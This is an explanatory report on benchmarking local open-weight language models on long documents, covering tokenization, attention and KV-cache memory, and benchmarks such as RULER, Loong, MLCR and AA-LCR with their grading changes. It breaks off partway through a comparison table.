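# Testing local language models on documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens

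## Long documents, language models and local hardware

Long-context reasoning benchmarks test whether a language model can read tens of thousands of tokens of real text and combine facts from several places into one answer. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and a language model is a program that answers questions by repeatedly computing which token is likely to come next. The strongest models run in data centres as hosted services, but many smaller ones can be downloaded for free and run on a gaming PC or a good laptop. A smaller model's specifications give little indication of whether it can handle a long company report or a folder of contracts. Knowing how the model processes text, and what the computer must hold in memory while it does so, helps in judging this.

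### How much text is 100,000 tokens?

A tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) gives the example of "Chuck", which is one token, "Mangione", which is two, and "flugelhorn", which is four. A token of ordinary English averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The count for the same text differs between models and languages, so a document that just fits one model may not fit another.

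By that rule, 10,000 tokens are about 7,500 words, and 100,000 tokens are about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. Business documents have more tokens per page than novels do. For *LEDGER*, Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues (2026) collected 4,999 corporate annual reports, which average 138 pages and 126,274 tokens, or roughly 915 tokens a page. At that density, 10,000 tokens fill about 11 pages and 100,000 fill about 110.

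Many working documents are much shorter than a full annual report. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) built its test AA-LCR (Artificial Analysis Long Context Reasoning) from 234 real documents. Each of the test's 100 questions is asked over about 100,000 tokens. The 92 company documents average about 16,000 tokens and the 23 legal ones about 10,000, so an input of 100,000 tokens is often several documents, such as six company documents or ten legal ones. But lengths vary widely. The contracts in CUAD, a collection that *LegalBench* (2023) reuses, run from a few pages to more than a hundred. The average 10-K, the annual filing that US law requires of listed companies, had about 42,000 words in 2013 according to a newspaper count cited in *FETILDA* (2022), which would be around 56,000 tokens. Some of the annual reports in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*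 (2026) exceed 700 pages, far more than fits in 100,000 tokens. It therefore helps to count the tokens in a set of documents before choosing a model for it.

### How a transformer reads a text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, the standard architecture according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). The model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer uses a mechanism called attention to adjust every vector based on the text around it.

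Attention computes three new vectors for each token. Its query represents what the token needs from the text before it, its key what it can offer to tokens further on, and its value the content it passes along. The model compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

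Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and softmax makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to one. This lets a model use the definition of "Tenant" on page 2 of a lease when it processes the word on page 40. A real layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, each with its own queries and keys.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later text can't change its keys and values. The software can therefore compute them once and store them in the KV cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey by Li, Wang and Chen (2026), describes the two phases of a run that uses this cache. During prefill, the model processes the whole input, many tokens at a time, and each attention layer writes their keys and values to the cache. During decode, the model generates its output one token at a time. At each layer, it compares the new token's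 query with all the cached keys and adds the token's own key and value to the cache.

Prefill and decode strain different parts of a computer. In prefill, the model compares every token with every earlier one, so the attention work grows with the square of the input length. Each attention head in each layer processes about 50 million query-key pairs for 10,000 tokens and about 5 billion for 100,000. The wait for the first word of the answer therefore depends on computing speed. Decode does little arithmetic per token but has to fetch the model's weights and the cache from memory each time, so memory speed usually limits it, as *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) explains. For an input of $S$ tokens and an output of $T$, Li and colleagues count $TS + T(T-1)/2$ reads of cached positions. A 1,000-token answer takes about 10 million reads after an input of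 10,000 tokens and about 100 million after 100,000.

The cache also takes up memory in proportion to the number of tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model of the Llama 3.1 type, it needs about 40 GiB at 128,000 tokens, on top of the memory for the model itself. If a user has many questions about the same document and puts the document first in the input and the question last, the software can keep the document's part of the cache and prefill only the new question. Moslonka and colleagues cut their prefill work about 21-fold this way.

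### What a context window promises

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, counting both input and output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from what the model learned in training. With a window of 128,000 tokens and an input of 100,000, the model has 28,000 left for its output, including any reasoning before the answer.

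Large context windows have become common. Anthropic offers a million tokens on several of its models, and Moslonka and colleagues note that even small models that run on local machines now accept hundreds of thousands. Window size measures only how much text a model can accept. A model that accepts 128,000 tokens will process a report of that length without an error, but it may still overlook a footnote or confuse two subsidiaries.

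In *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, the blogger nrehiew distinguishes whether the last token can attend to the first, whether the model understands what it finds there, and whether it can do real work with it. An advertised context window describes only the first of these. When nrehiew asked models to find and repair one broken function in a long run of code, several well-known 2025 models did worse long before 128,000 tokens, and some before 32,000. This is a rough measurement, with only 20 samples at each length. Chroma's *Context Rot* also tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to praise long windows, also warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall fall as the token count rises.

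### Looking up a figure and working one out

How much of this decline a test reveals depends on the task. In a retrieval test, the answer is stated in one or a few places in the text, and the model only has to find it. The best-known kind is the "needle in a haystack" test. In one example that nrehiew reproduces, the sentence "The special magic number for XXX is 12345" appears in the middle of an essay about startups, and the model has to give the number. In long-document synthesis, the answer is not stated anywhere, and the model has to derive it from several parts of the text.

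In a hypothetical example, a food company publishes a 110-page annual report of about 100,000 tokens, and someone asks a model for the frozen-food division's 2025 revenue. The figure, 240 million euros, is in a table on page 61, so the model only needs to copy it.

Now the same person asks whether the division grew in 2025, excluding any business it bought that year. The table on page 61 lists revenue of 240 million for 2025 and 200 million for 2024. The 2025 figure includes 36 million from a bakery that the division bought in April, according to a note on page 94. Another note, on page 78, shows that the company moved its ready meals into the division at the start of 2025, so the 2024 figure leaves out their 12 million in sales that year. The fair comparison is 240 − 36 = 204 million against 200 + 12 = 212 million, which means the division shrank by 3.8%.

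| Passages the model uses | Comparison (million euros) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 240 against 200 | grew 20% |
| Table and ready-meals note | 240 against 212 | grew 13% |
| Table and bakery note | 204 against 200 | grew 2% |
| All three | 204 against 212 | shrank 3.8% |

Every wrong answer in the table comes from correct arithmetic on real figures from the report, so a reader in a hurry would accept any of them. The question doesn't mention ready meals, so searching for the question's words won't find page 78. The model has to identify the note as relevant and apply it correctly.

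Looking things up in a real report is harder than finding a magic number. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* points out that the same quantity can appear in the summary pages, the financial statements and the management commentary, sometimes under different names. But success at lookup is a poor guide to performance on more demanding tasks. Ministral-3-14B, a small open model that Moslonka and colleagues tested, found 87.9% of the figures when asked for one at a time and 41.4% when asked for all 31 in a single pass. Extracting all 31 still doesn't test synthesis, because the model didn't have to relate the figures to each other.

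### Models to run at home

People who run models on their own hardware usually cite privacy, cost, and choice and control, the reasons listed in an introductory guide from Puget Systems, which sells workstations. With a local model, a contract under a confidentiality clause never has to leave the building. Control matters particularly for testing, because a hosted model can change or disappear, while a downloaded file stays the same. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of geographic questions, pins its model versions so that anyone with the same weights can repeat the runs. The savings are less certain. Hosted services charge by the token, which adds up when each question includes 100,000 tokens, but someone with ten reports a year would hardly save enough to cover the price of a graphics card.

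The file that people download contains the model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine what the model does with an input. "Parameters" is a slightly wider term, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) distinguish open-weight models from open-source models, which people must also be free to use, study, modify and share. Meta, for example, restricts what people may do with its downloadable models (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026).

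In this report, a local model is one that runs on a single consumer graphics card or a single personal computer. Some open-weight models are too large to qualify. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, has a 658 GB file, and Willison (2025) quotes a developer who got it working on two Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each. Frontier systems are the strongest models available at a given date, and most people can use them only through a hosted service. The models that count as frontier change quickly. OpenAI's o3 led AA-LCR when Artificial Analysis launched the test in August 2025, and by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in Artificial Analysis's general index.

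A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active. Each layer contains many alternative blocks, called "experts", and a small network picks a few of them for each token. Total parameters are all those in the file, and active parameters are the ones used to process a single token. A model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters needs as much memory as a 30-billion-parameter model but generates text at closer to the speed of a 3-billion-parameter one.

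Quantization, which freeCodeCamp's *Run and customize LLMs locally with Ollama* likens to compression, shrinks the model file by storing each weight in fewer bits, at some risk to accuracy. The smaller version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss has 21 billion parameters, which would take up 42 GB at 16 bits each and about 10.5 GB at four. Software can quantize the KV cache as well. Hybrid models also save memory because only some of their layers use full attention. The other layers keep a fixed-size summary, so the cache grows more slowly as the text gets longer.

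Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before the answer. The user may never see these steps, but they count as output tokens and take up room in the context window. Reasoning can produce a lot of tokens. On AA-LCR, Artificial Analysis counted 2.7 million output tokens for o3 and 22,000 for Amazon's Nova Premier. A home computer generates tokens one at a time and fairly slowly, so a difference like that can make the wait much longer.

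Consumer graphics cards suitable for this work commonly have 16, 24 or 32 GB of dedicated memory. The data-centre processors in the survey by Li and colleagues have between 40 and 192 GB, and hosted services can combine several of them. The alternative at home is a computer with unified memory, such as a recent Mac, in which the main and graphics processors share one pool. That pool can be far larger than a graphics card's memory, but it is usually slower than a fast card's. Such a computer may therefore hold a model and cache too large for any single consumer card, but take longer to answer.

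## Choosing a benchmark for long documents

The choice of benchmark can change how well a local model appears to handle long documents. For example, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Nemotron 3 Super, its open-weight hybrid model with 120 billion parameters, scored 96.3% on the RULER benchmark with inputs of 256,000 tokens and 58.3% on AA-LCR with inputs of about 100,000. The lower score came from the shorter inputs, so length alone can't explain the gap.

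A benchmark's design affects what its scores mean. The questions may test retrieval or synthesis. The text may be real or generated, and its length may be fixed or adjustable. The model may choose from listed answers or write its own, and the designers may publish the questions or keep them secret.

### Needles and RULER

A needle test like the one with the magic number takes little work to build. RULER, a benchmark from 2024, extends the idea with harder tasks. In one, several magic numbers appear under different keywords, and the model has to give the number for one of them. In another, the text assigns a value to a variable and copies it from variable to variable, and the model has to list every variable that ends up with that value. In a third, the model has to name the most frequent words in a very long list.

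Scripts can generate RULER's test items at any length, grading needs no judgement, and the model can't have memorised the answers. Failures are also easy to interpret. A model that can't find a plain sentence in 60,000 tokens is unlikely to combine information from three footnotes at that length, so a short run can save days of further testing.

High scores are less informative. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, left out RULER's aggregation tasks, such as the word count, because frontier models had saturated them, meaning that they all score close to the maximum. NVIDIA's figures for three open-weight models show how little a nearly perfect score can reveal:

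| Model | RULER, 256,000 tokens | RULER, 1 million tokens | AA-LCR, about 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 96.3 | 91.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 96.7 | 91.3 | 66.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.3 | 22.3 | 51.0 |

Nemotron and Qwen3.5 are only 0.4 points apart on RULER at 256,000 tokens, but Qwen3.5 leads by 8.6 points on AA-LCR. gpt-oss-120b is 44 points behind Nemotron on RULER but only 7 behind on AA-LCR. Its context window holds about 131,000 tokens, enough for an AA-LCR input but only half of a RULER input at this length, which probably explains much of its low RULER score. NVIDIA has an interest in these results because Nemotron is its own model, but it published its test settings and reported a higher AA-LCR score for Qwen3.5.

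These scores show that a model can score 96% on RULER at 256,000 tokens and still fail two in five questions about 100,000 tokens of real documents, but not that the length of the input caused those failures. AA-LCR's questions might also be hard on two pages of text, and NVIDIA gives no score for a short version of them. A few of the failures may have been correct answers marked wrong, since Artificial Analysis later corrected 16 answer keys in this 100-question test, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

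### Generated puzzles and real documents

Huang and colleagues compared artificial and realistic tasks on a larger scale by running 26 models on ATLAS, which combines nine tests with 6,438 questions in total. Three of the tests are generated puzzles. In GraphWalks, for instance, the input is a long list of links between made-up points, and the model has to name every point at a given number of steps from a starting point. Four tests imitate applications, such as finding the passages that answer a question, understanding a code repository or remembering a long conversation. The other two are AA-LCR and LongBench v2, a collection of multiple-choice questions.

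The models' puzzle scores accounted for only 61% of the variation in their application scores at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 ranked 3rd of 26 on the puzzles and 12th on the applications. Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, ranked 18th on the puzzles and 6th on the applications, so a buyer who relied on puzzle scores would have missed one of the better models for practical work. The application tests are also partly artificial. For example, language models wrote the conversations, and this may favour similar models.

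Real documents contain near-duplicates, changing definitions and specialist vocabulary, which synthetic documents usually lack. But a model may have been trained on a public report and answer from memory. Writing good questions about real documents also takes people much longer than generating questions with a script.

Of the older benchmarks, Loong (2024) most closely resembles work with a folder of business documents. Each question comes with a set of financial reports, legal cases or academic papers, in length bands that start at 10,000 tokens. Loong labels its questions by the type of reasoning they need, so readers can see which types a model gets wrong. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) used Loong to compare ten systems, nearly all of them running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is small enough to run locally. The table gives results for two of these systems, with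 an invented example for each question type. R3Con, the researchers' own software, has the model summarise the documents and organise their contents before it answers. HippoRAG2 links facts from the documents in a graph and retrieves from it.

| Question type | Invented example with eight annual reports | R3Con | HippoRAG2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight locating | What operating cash flow did company C report? | 66.0% | 46.7% |
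| Comparison | Which of the eight companies reported the highest? | 50.0% | 13.3% |
| Chain of reasoning | How did one company's debt change from report to report? | 33.7% | 0.3% |
| Clustering | Which companies' margins rose, fell or stayed level? | 23.3% | 0.4% |

HippoRAG2 correctly answers almost half of the lookup questions and almost none of the clustering questions, so an overall average depends heavily on how many questions of each type the benchmark contains. Results also vary by subject. R3Con answered 50.6% of the financial questions correctly, 27.6% of those on academic papers and 24.3% of the legal ones. All these figures measure a model together with its software, and the same model might do better or worse if it read the whole set of documents in one prompt.

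### Fixed and adjustable lengths

LongBench v2 covers more kinds of material than Loong. Its 503 questions cover single documents, sets of documents, long lists of worked examples, dialogue histories, code repositories and structured data. In a typical item, the model might read a 90-page inquiry report and pick which of four explanations for a bridge closure fits all the evidence.

The length of each text is fixed, however, and ranges from about 8,000 words to 2 million, or very roughly 11,000 to 2.7 million tokens. When a text exceeds the model's context window, evaluators commonly cut out the middle, as Huang and colleagues did in their tests. The model then answers without part of the evidence, so its score depends on the size of its window as well as how well it reads. Someone testing a local model can avoid this by using only the questions whose texts fit, but the result can't be compared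 with published overall scores.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, criticise fixed lengths because they suit only models with certain window sizes and give no indication of where a model starts to fail. They also point out that most benchmark scores mix two things: how well a model copes with long input, and how good it is at the task in the first place. Their benchmark uses realistic tasks at lengths that the tester can set, with a metric designed to separate long-context ability from baseline ability. A relative change is a simple way to make this separation:

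$$LC_\ell = \frac{S_\ell - S_{\text{short}}}{S_{\text{short}}}$$

Here $S_\ell$ is the model's score at length $\ell$, and $S_{\text{short}}$ is its score on the same kind of task with a short input. Suppose model A scores 80 on short inputs and 60 at 100,000 tokens, while model B scores 50 and 45. Then $LC$ is (60 − 80)/80 = −25% for A and (45 − 50)/50 = −10% for B. Model B's score falls less, but A still answers more questions correctly at 100,000 tokens. $LC$ helps with diagnosis, because a model with a large drop might do well on shorter extracts. The score at the intended length matters more for choosing a model.

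Huang and colleagues use a ratio of the same form to compare a model's summary score up to 128,000 tokens with its score up to a million. By that measure, GPT-5.2 and Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B decline almost equally, by 21% and 22%. But the ratio doesn't reflect the large difference in their scores, which fall from 73.7 to 58.2 for GPT-5.2 and from 42.4 to 33.1 for Kimi-Linear.

To calculate those summary scores, Huang and colleagues test most abilities at eight lengths, each double the last, from 8,000 tokens to a million. For each ability they then take the area under the curve of scores $s$ against lengths $\ell$:

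$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{\ell_n - \ell_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (\ell_{i+1} - \ell_i)\,\frac{s(\ell_i) + s(\ell_{i+1})}{2}$$

The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and weights the average by the distance between the two lengths. Each length is double the one before, so the longer lengths get most of the weight. In the summary for 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the weights are 3% at 8,000, 10% at 16,000, 20% at 32,000, 40% at 64,000 and 27% at 128,000. Scores at individual lengths are therefore more useful for documents of up to 15,000 tokens, since the summary mostly reflects performance on inputs several times longer.

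The overall ATLAS score is the harmonic mean of three category averages: puzzles, applications, and the pair of AA-LCR and LongBench v2. A harmonic mean gives extra weight to the weakest category, so scores of 90, 90 and 30 give 54 rather than the ordinary average of 70. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 77.8. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the smallest of the open-weight models and one that a home computer can run, came last with 33.4.

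### How to grade, and what to keep secret

A script can grade multiple-choice questions instantly and without disputes. But a model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. If it knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/4$, so a score of 55% corresponds to knowing 40%. The options can also give hints that a model wouldn't get at work. In the frozen-food example, a list that included "shrank 3.8%" would alert the model that the obvious answer of 20% growth might be missing something.

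Open-ended answers are closer to real use but harder to grade. Numbers and names are fairly easy to check, and a second language model can judge whether a short answer matches the official one, as in AA-LCR. Long answers are more difficult. Huang and colleagues excluded summaries from ATLAS because counting shared words is a poor measure of quality and a grading model's grades can change between versions.

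Developers may train on a benchmark's published questions, by accident or otherwise, which inflates later scores. Keeping the questions secret avoids this, but then only the organisation that holds them can run the test, and it is unlikely to test someone's particular quantized file on request. Someone running a local model can get some of the benefit of secrecy by writing a few questions about private documents that have never been online.

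### MLCR, a benchmark of medical records

The Medical Long Context Reasoning benchmark, or MLCR, combines several of these approaches, and its inputs fall entirely between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* introduced it in the summer of 2026. Wisedocs works on documents for medical claims, and it modelled the questions on those that claims professionals ask. The benchmark has ten synthetic cases of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, each with 50 to 150 summaries from different medical specialties. The questions come in six tiers:

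| Tier | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Easy | Find one clearly labelled fact | When and how did the injury happen? |
| 2. Medium | Combine a few facts from a few visits | How many operations did the patient have? |
| 3. Hard | Follow a thread through the whole record | What was the longest gap in treatment? |
| 4. Expert | Add clinical judgement to the whole record | Why can't the claimant return to work? |
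| 5. Compound | Answer several questions in one prompt | What operations took place, and how much physical therapy followed? |
| 6. Hallucination check | Answer one part and recognise that the record doesn't cover the other | Which medication did the patient take, and what did a specialist (whom no document mentions) recommend? |

To answer the question about the longest gap between visits in a record of 150 visits, the model has to compare 149 intervals. In tier 6, a model fails if it refuses the whole question or invents the missing half. The same situation arises when someone asks about a clause that isn't in a contract.

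Wisedocs tested 11 commercial models on the first version. On the hardest questions, increasing reasoning to a medium setting improved some models' results and worsened others'. Answers also varied considerably between runs of the same model, so a single run can be misleading.

#### Three judges and a new rubric

Because the answers can be long, Wisedocs uses three language models as judges, originally Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A majority of the judges decides whether an answer is accurate, with no false statements, and complete, with nothing important missing. In the first version, answers more than three times as long as the human reference answer failed before they reached the judges.

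Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* (August 2026) reports that the judges applied the rubric very differently. Claude Opus tended to reward a convincing overall story and overlook wrong details, while GPT-5.5 checked each rubric item strictly. The two agreed on whether answers were accurate only 12.9% of the time in the calibration sample. If that figure is the plain share of matching verdicts, it is far below the 50% expected from coin tosses, so one judge must have passed most of the answers that the other failed.

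Part of the cause was a flaw in the instructions, which let judges count an omission as an inaccuracy. Wisedocs rewrote them so that an omission affects only completeness. It also told the judges to check every claim against the medical record instead of relying on the reference answer, as they had before. For completeness, an answer now needs the same reasoning steps as the reference answer and comparably specific evidence, though it may cite different visits. If the reference answer mentions that no doctor documented something, the answer must mention it too. Wisedocs also relaxed the length limit to five times the length of the reference answer.

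Agreement on accuracy rose to 62.3% between Opus and GPT-5.5, and from 12.5% to 47.9% between Gemini and GPT-5.5, though the second pair still disagreed on more than half of the sample. Judges can also agree on a wrong grade, so a small set of answers graded by people remains the better check.

#### What the scores mean

Artificial Analysis runs a separate version, MLCR-AA, on 60 secret questions from the difficult tiers, three times each. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 64.4%. Most strong models made few factual errors but left out a good deal. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 93.7% for accuracy and 33.9% for completeness. Someone who relies on a model's summary of a case might not notice omissions if every sentence in the summary is true.

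Claude Opus 5 scored 88.6% for accuracy and 86.1% for completeness in the configuration with its highest completeness score, but no Opus 5 configuration scored above 59.4% overall. Wisedocs explains that some answers pass one check but not the other. That can't fully explain the gap, because even if no answer failed both checks, 100 − 11.4 − 13.9 = 74.7% would have passed both. The length limit probably accounts for much of the difference, since Wisedocs reports accuracy only for answers that reached the judges.

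By early December 2026, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* had fallen from 64.4% in August to 43.9%, for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed with 41.7% each. GPT-6.2 Sol had the best accuracy, at 98.9%, and Sonnet 5.5 had the best completeness, at 64.8%. The August and December scores aren't comparable because Artificial Analysis now uses Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 as judges, and an answer passes only if at least two of them each find it both complete and accurate. Small differences between models also mean little. Each model gave 180 answers, so Fable 5.2's lead over the next two amounts to four answers.

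#### Adding irrelevant forms

Wisedocs also tested whether irrelevant paperwork worsens a model's results. It filled in 34 types of form, including Medicare forms and vehicle inspection reports, with invented personal data and inserted their text at random points in the medical record. Adding filler effectively makes the length of the cases adjustable. At four filler pages for each real page, a 25,000-token case would grow to about 125,000 tokens if the pages were equally long. The software inserts the same filler in the same places each time, so all models are tested with the same distractions.

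The forms reduced accuracy only slightly. The effect was largest for smaller commercial models with reasoning turned off, so owners of local models have reason to repeat the experiment. The result probably understates the problem with real files, because a model can recognise that a vehicle inspection has nothing to do with a back injury. An outdated report on the same patient would be more confusing, and Wisedocs plans to add such misleading material.

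Lengthening the same case is a better way to test the effect of length than comparing different cases. In a further run with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the shortest cases had the lowest accuracy, presumably because their questions happened to be harder. A tester who had compared short cases with long ones might have concluded that length improves accuracy.

The ten cases, more than 100 questions from tiers 1 to 3 and the testing software are public. Someone with a local model can therefore run the easier half of MLCR, including the filler experiment, but can't produce a score comparable to those on the MLCR-AA leaderboard.

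### Matching the test to the documents

For documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, a sensible first step is to run RULER at the intended length and discard any model that does badly. The next benchmark should use documents as similar as possible to the real ones. MLCR suits case files and other records that build up over time, Loong suits sets of similar documents, and AA-LCR covers several kinds of report at the top of the range. ATLAS is more useful as a source of published results than as a test to run at home, because it takes thousands of runs, many of them far longer than 100,000 tokens.

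| Benchmark | Input length | Material | Scoring | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle test | Any | One planted fact in filler text | Text match | Checking that the software passes the whole input to the model |
| RULER | Any; NVIDIA went up to 1 million tokens | Generated retrieval, tracking and counting tasks | Text match | Ruling out weak models quickly |
| Loong | Bands from 10,000 tokens up | Financial reports, legal cases, academic papers | Language model as judge | Finding which type of reasoning fails |
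| LongBench v2 | About 8,000 to 2 million words | Documents, dialogues, code and structured data | Four-option multiple choice | Broad comparison without a judge |
| ATLAS | 8,000 to 1 million tokens for most tests | Puzzles, applications, and two existing benchmarks | Mostly automatic, combined across lengths | Seeing how different abilities decline with length |
| 100-LongBench | Adjustable | Realistic tasks | Long-input results separated from baseline ability | Telling a weak model from one that copes badly with length |
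| AA-LCR | About 100,000 tokens | Sets of real reports, legal texts and other documents | Language model compares short answers | Synthesis at the top of the range |
| MLCR, public tiers | 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, more with filler | Synthetic medical cases | Three judges, for accuracy and completeness | Testing a local model on case files |
| MLCR-AA | 25,000 to 64,000 tokens | The same kind of case, with secret questions | Three judges; an answer must pass both checks | Comparing hosted systems on hard synthesis |

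## How AA-LCR tests reasoning across documents

Developers such as NVIDIA quote AA-LCR scores for their new models, so many people see a score before they run any test themselves. To judge what a score of 65% implies for a folder of reports or contracts, readers need to know what the questions require and how the answers are graded. The grading has changed enough since 2025 that the same model can have two scores 14 points apart.

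### What the model has to read

The benchmark has 100 questions about 30 sets of documents, and the model receives one set with each question. The table uses the counts that Artificial Analysis published at launch.

| Material | Questions | Sets | Documents | Average tokens per document | Average tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company documents | 63 | 16 | 92 | 16,046 | 92,265 |
| Government consultations | 11 | 3 | 60 | 5,421 | 108,418 |
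| Industry reports | 8 | 4 | 18 | 22,817 | 102,675 |
| Legal | 6 | 2 | 23 | 10,133 | 116,525 |
| Marketing | 6 | 2 | 16 | 13,606 | 108,847 |
| Academic | 5 | 2 | 14 | 15,984 | 111,888 |
| Survey reports | 1 | 1 | 11 | 8,459 | 93,046 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 234 | 12,734 | 99,325 |

Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-LCR v1.1*, describes the material as documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. This range refers to single documents rather than the total input, and even then it is loose, since the average consultation document has only about 5,400 tokens. The document sets average between 92,000 and 117,000 tokens in every category. A model therefore gets one score for inputs of about 100,000 tokens, which doesn't show how it would do at 20,000. A good score is reassuring for someone whose documents have 15,000 tokens, but a poor one is hard to interpret.

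Artificial Analysis also publishes the prompt. The documents come first, each between a numbered opening line and a closing line, and the question comes last. Anyone who repeats the test has to load the files in the listed order. Because the question comes last, a tester can reuse the KV cache across questions that list the same files in the same order. This would cut the prefill for the whole benchmark from about 9.8 million tokens to 3 million.

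Artificial Analysis says a model needs a context window of at least 128,000 tokens, as counted by OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer. In a window of that size, the legal document sets leave only about 11,500 tokens for the reasoning and the answer, and possibly fewer with the model's own tokenizer.

### How students wrote and checked the questions

More than a dozen undergraduates on short-term contracts wrote or checked the questions with staff of Artificial Analysis. The questions had to be practical, require several documents, and be ones that three weaker models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash) got wrong. The writers could test their drafts on these models but not on frontier models. If they had tested them on o3, for example, they might have kept the questions it happened to get wrong, which would have made its score misleadingly low.

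The same bias does affect the three models the writers used. A low score for Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, is partly a result of selecting questions it had failed.

Selecting questions this way can also preserve mistakes. If the official answer to a draft question is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so the question looks suitably hard and stays in. Human testers were the main safeguard against this. They worked from the same documents as the models, and each typically answered 40 to 60% of the questions correctly on the first attempt. When they saw the official answers, they largely agreed with them. The team revised or discarded questions that failed the check, and at least one tester solved each remaining question.

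The human results show that the questions are answerable but laborious. However, the results are a weak measure of what people can do. Reading one document set at 250 words a minute would take about five hours, so the testers presumably searched and skimmed. An accountant with a free day might do much better. Testers who see an official answer after a long search may also accept it too readily. About a year after the launch, Artificial Analysis corrected 16 answers that had all passed this check.

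### A sample question, step by step

The sample question Artificial Analysis published is about a company whose operating income fell 13.5% from one quarter to the next. The model has to name the company and give its adjusted EBITDA for the quarter of the decline. (EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and the adjusted figure also excludes items the company considers unusual.) The official answer is Equinix, a data-centre operator, with $901 million.

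The question mentions neither Equinix nor the quarter, so the model can't begin by looking up the right report. It has to take these steps:

1. Find the operating income for each company and quarter, along with the figure for the quarter before.
2. Calculate the percentage changes, unless the report already gives them.
3. Identify the one company and quarter with a decline of 13.5%.
4. Find the adjusted EBITDA for that company and quarter.
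5. Give both the name and the amount.

The table illustrates steps 1 to 3 with invented figures for three companies, in millions of dollars.

| Company | Same quarter last year | Previous quarter | This quarter | Change on last year | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 260 | 250 | 225 | −13.5% | −10.0% |
| B | 380 | 400 | 346 | −8.9% | −13.5% |
| C | 300 | 310 | 335 | +11.7% | +8.1% |

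Company B is the right choice. Company reports often compare a quarter with the same quarter of the previous year, and a model that makes this comparison would choose company A and then correctly copy A's adjusted EBITDA. A model that chooses the right company can still get step 4 wrong if it takes the figure from a neighbouring column or uses unadjusted EBITDA.

Other questions require the model to apply exclusion rules to legal cases, track a figure over time and identify when it crosses a threshold, or classify documents and pick out the relevant ones.

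The language model that grades the answers receives the question, the official answer and the tested model's answer, and replies "correct" or "incorrect". There is no partial credit, so a model that names Equinix but gives the wrong quarter's EBITDA scores the same as one that names another company. The grading model doesn't receive the documents, so it can't check whether the official answer is right.

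### Version 1.1 and the 16 corrected answers

Artificial Analysis moved AA-LCR to version 1.1 in September 2026. Besides the 16 corrected answers, this version has a new system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question) to clarify how the grading works. The grading model is GPT-5.6 Luna, which replaced Qwen3 235B in August. Artificial Analysis chose Luna after comparing its verdicts with human judgement. The company warns that scores from versions 1.0 and 1.1 aren't directly comparable.

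Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was scored on both versions. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 74.7% in July 2026, before the changes, and Artificial Analysis reports 88.7% on version 1.1. According to IntuitionLabs, Moonshot attributes its AA-LCR figures to Artificial Analysis, so the same organisation produced both scores. Both runs used the maximum reasoning setting, so the 14-point rise comes from the benchmark rather than the model.

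The corrected answers alone could explain Kimi K3's higher score on version 1.1. If all 16 old answers led the grader to reject correct responses, a perfect model would have scored 84% on version 1.0. Kimi K3 scored 74.7%, which is 89% of that maximum, and it scored almost exactly 89% on version 1.1.

Scores from another tester, Mercor, allow a rough check of this estimate. Mercor sells expert-written training data to AI developers. It also runs many public benchmarks itself and publishes the results in *APEX Benchmarks*. The table compares three models' version 1.0 scores, divided by 0.84, with their version 1.1 scores.

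| Model | Version 1.0 (%) | Version 1.0 divided by 0.84 (%) | Version 1.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
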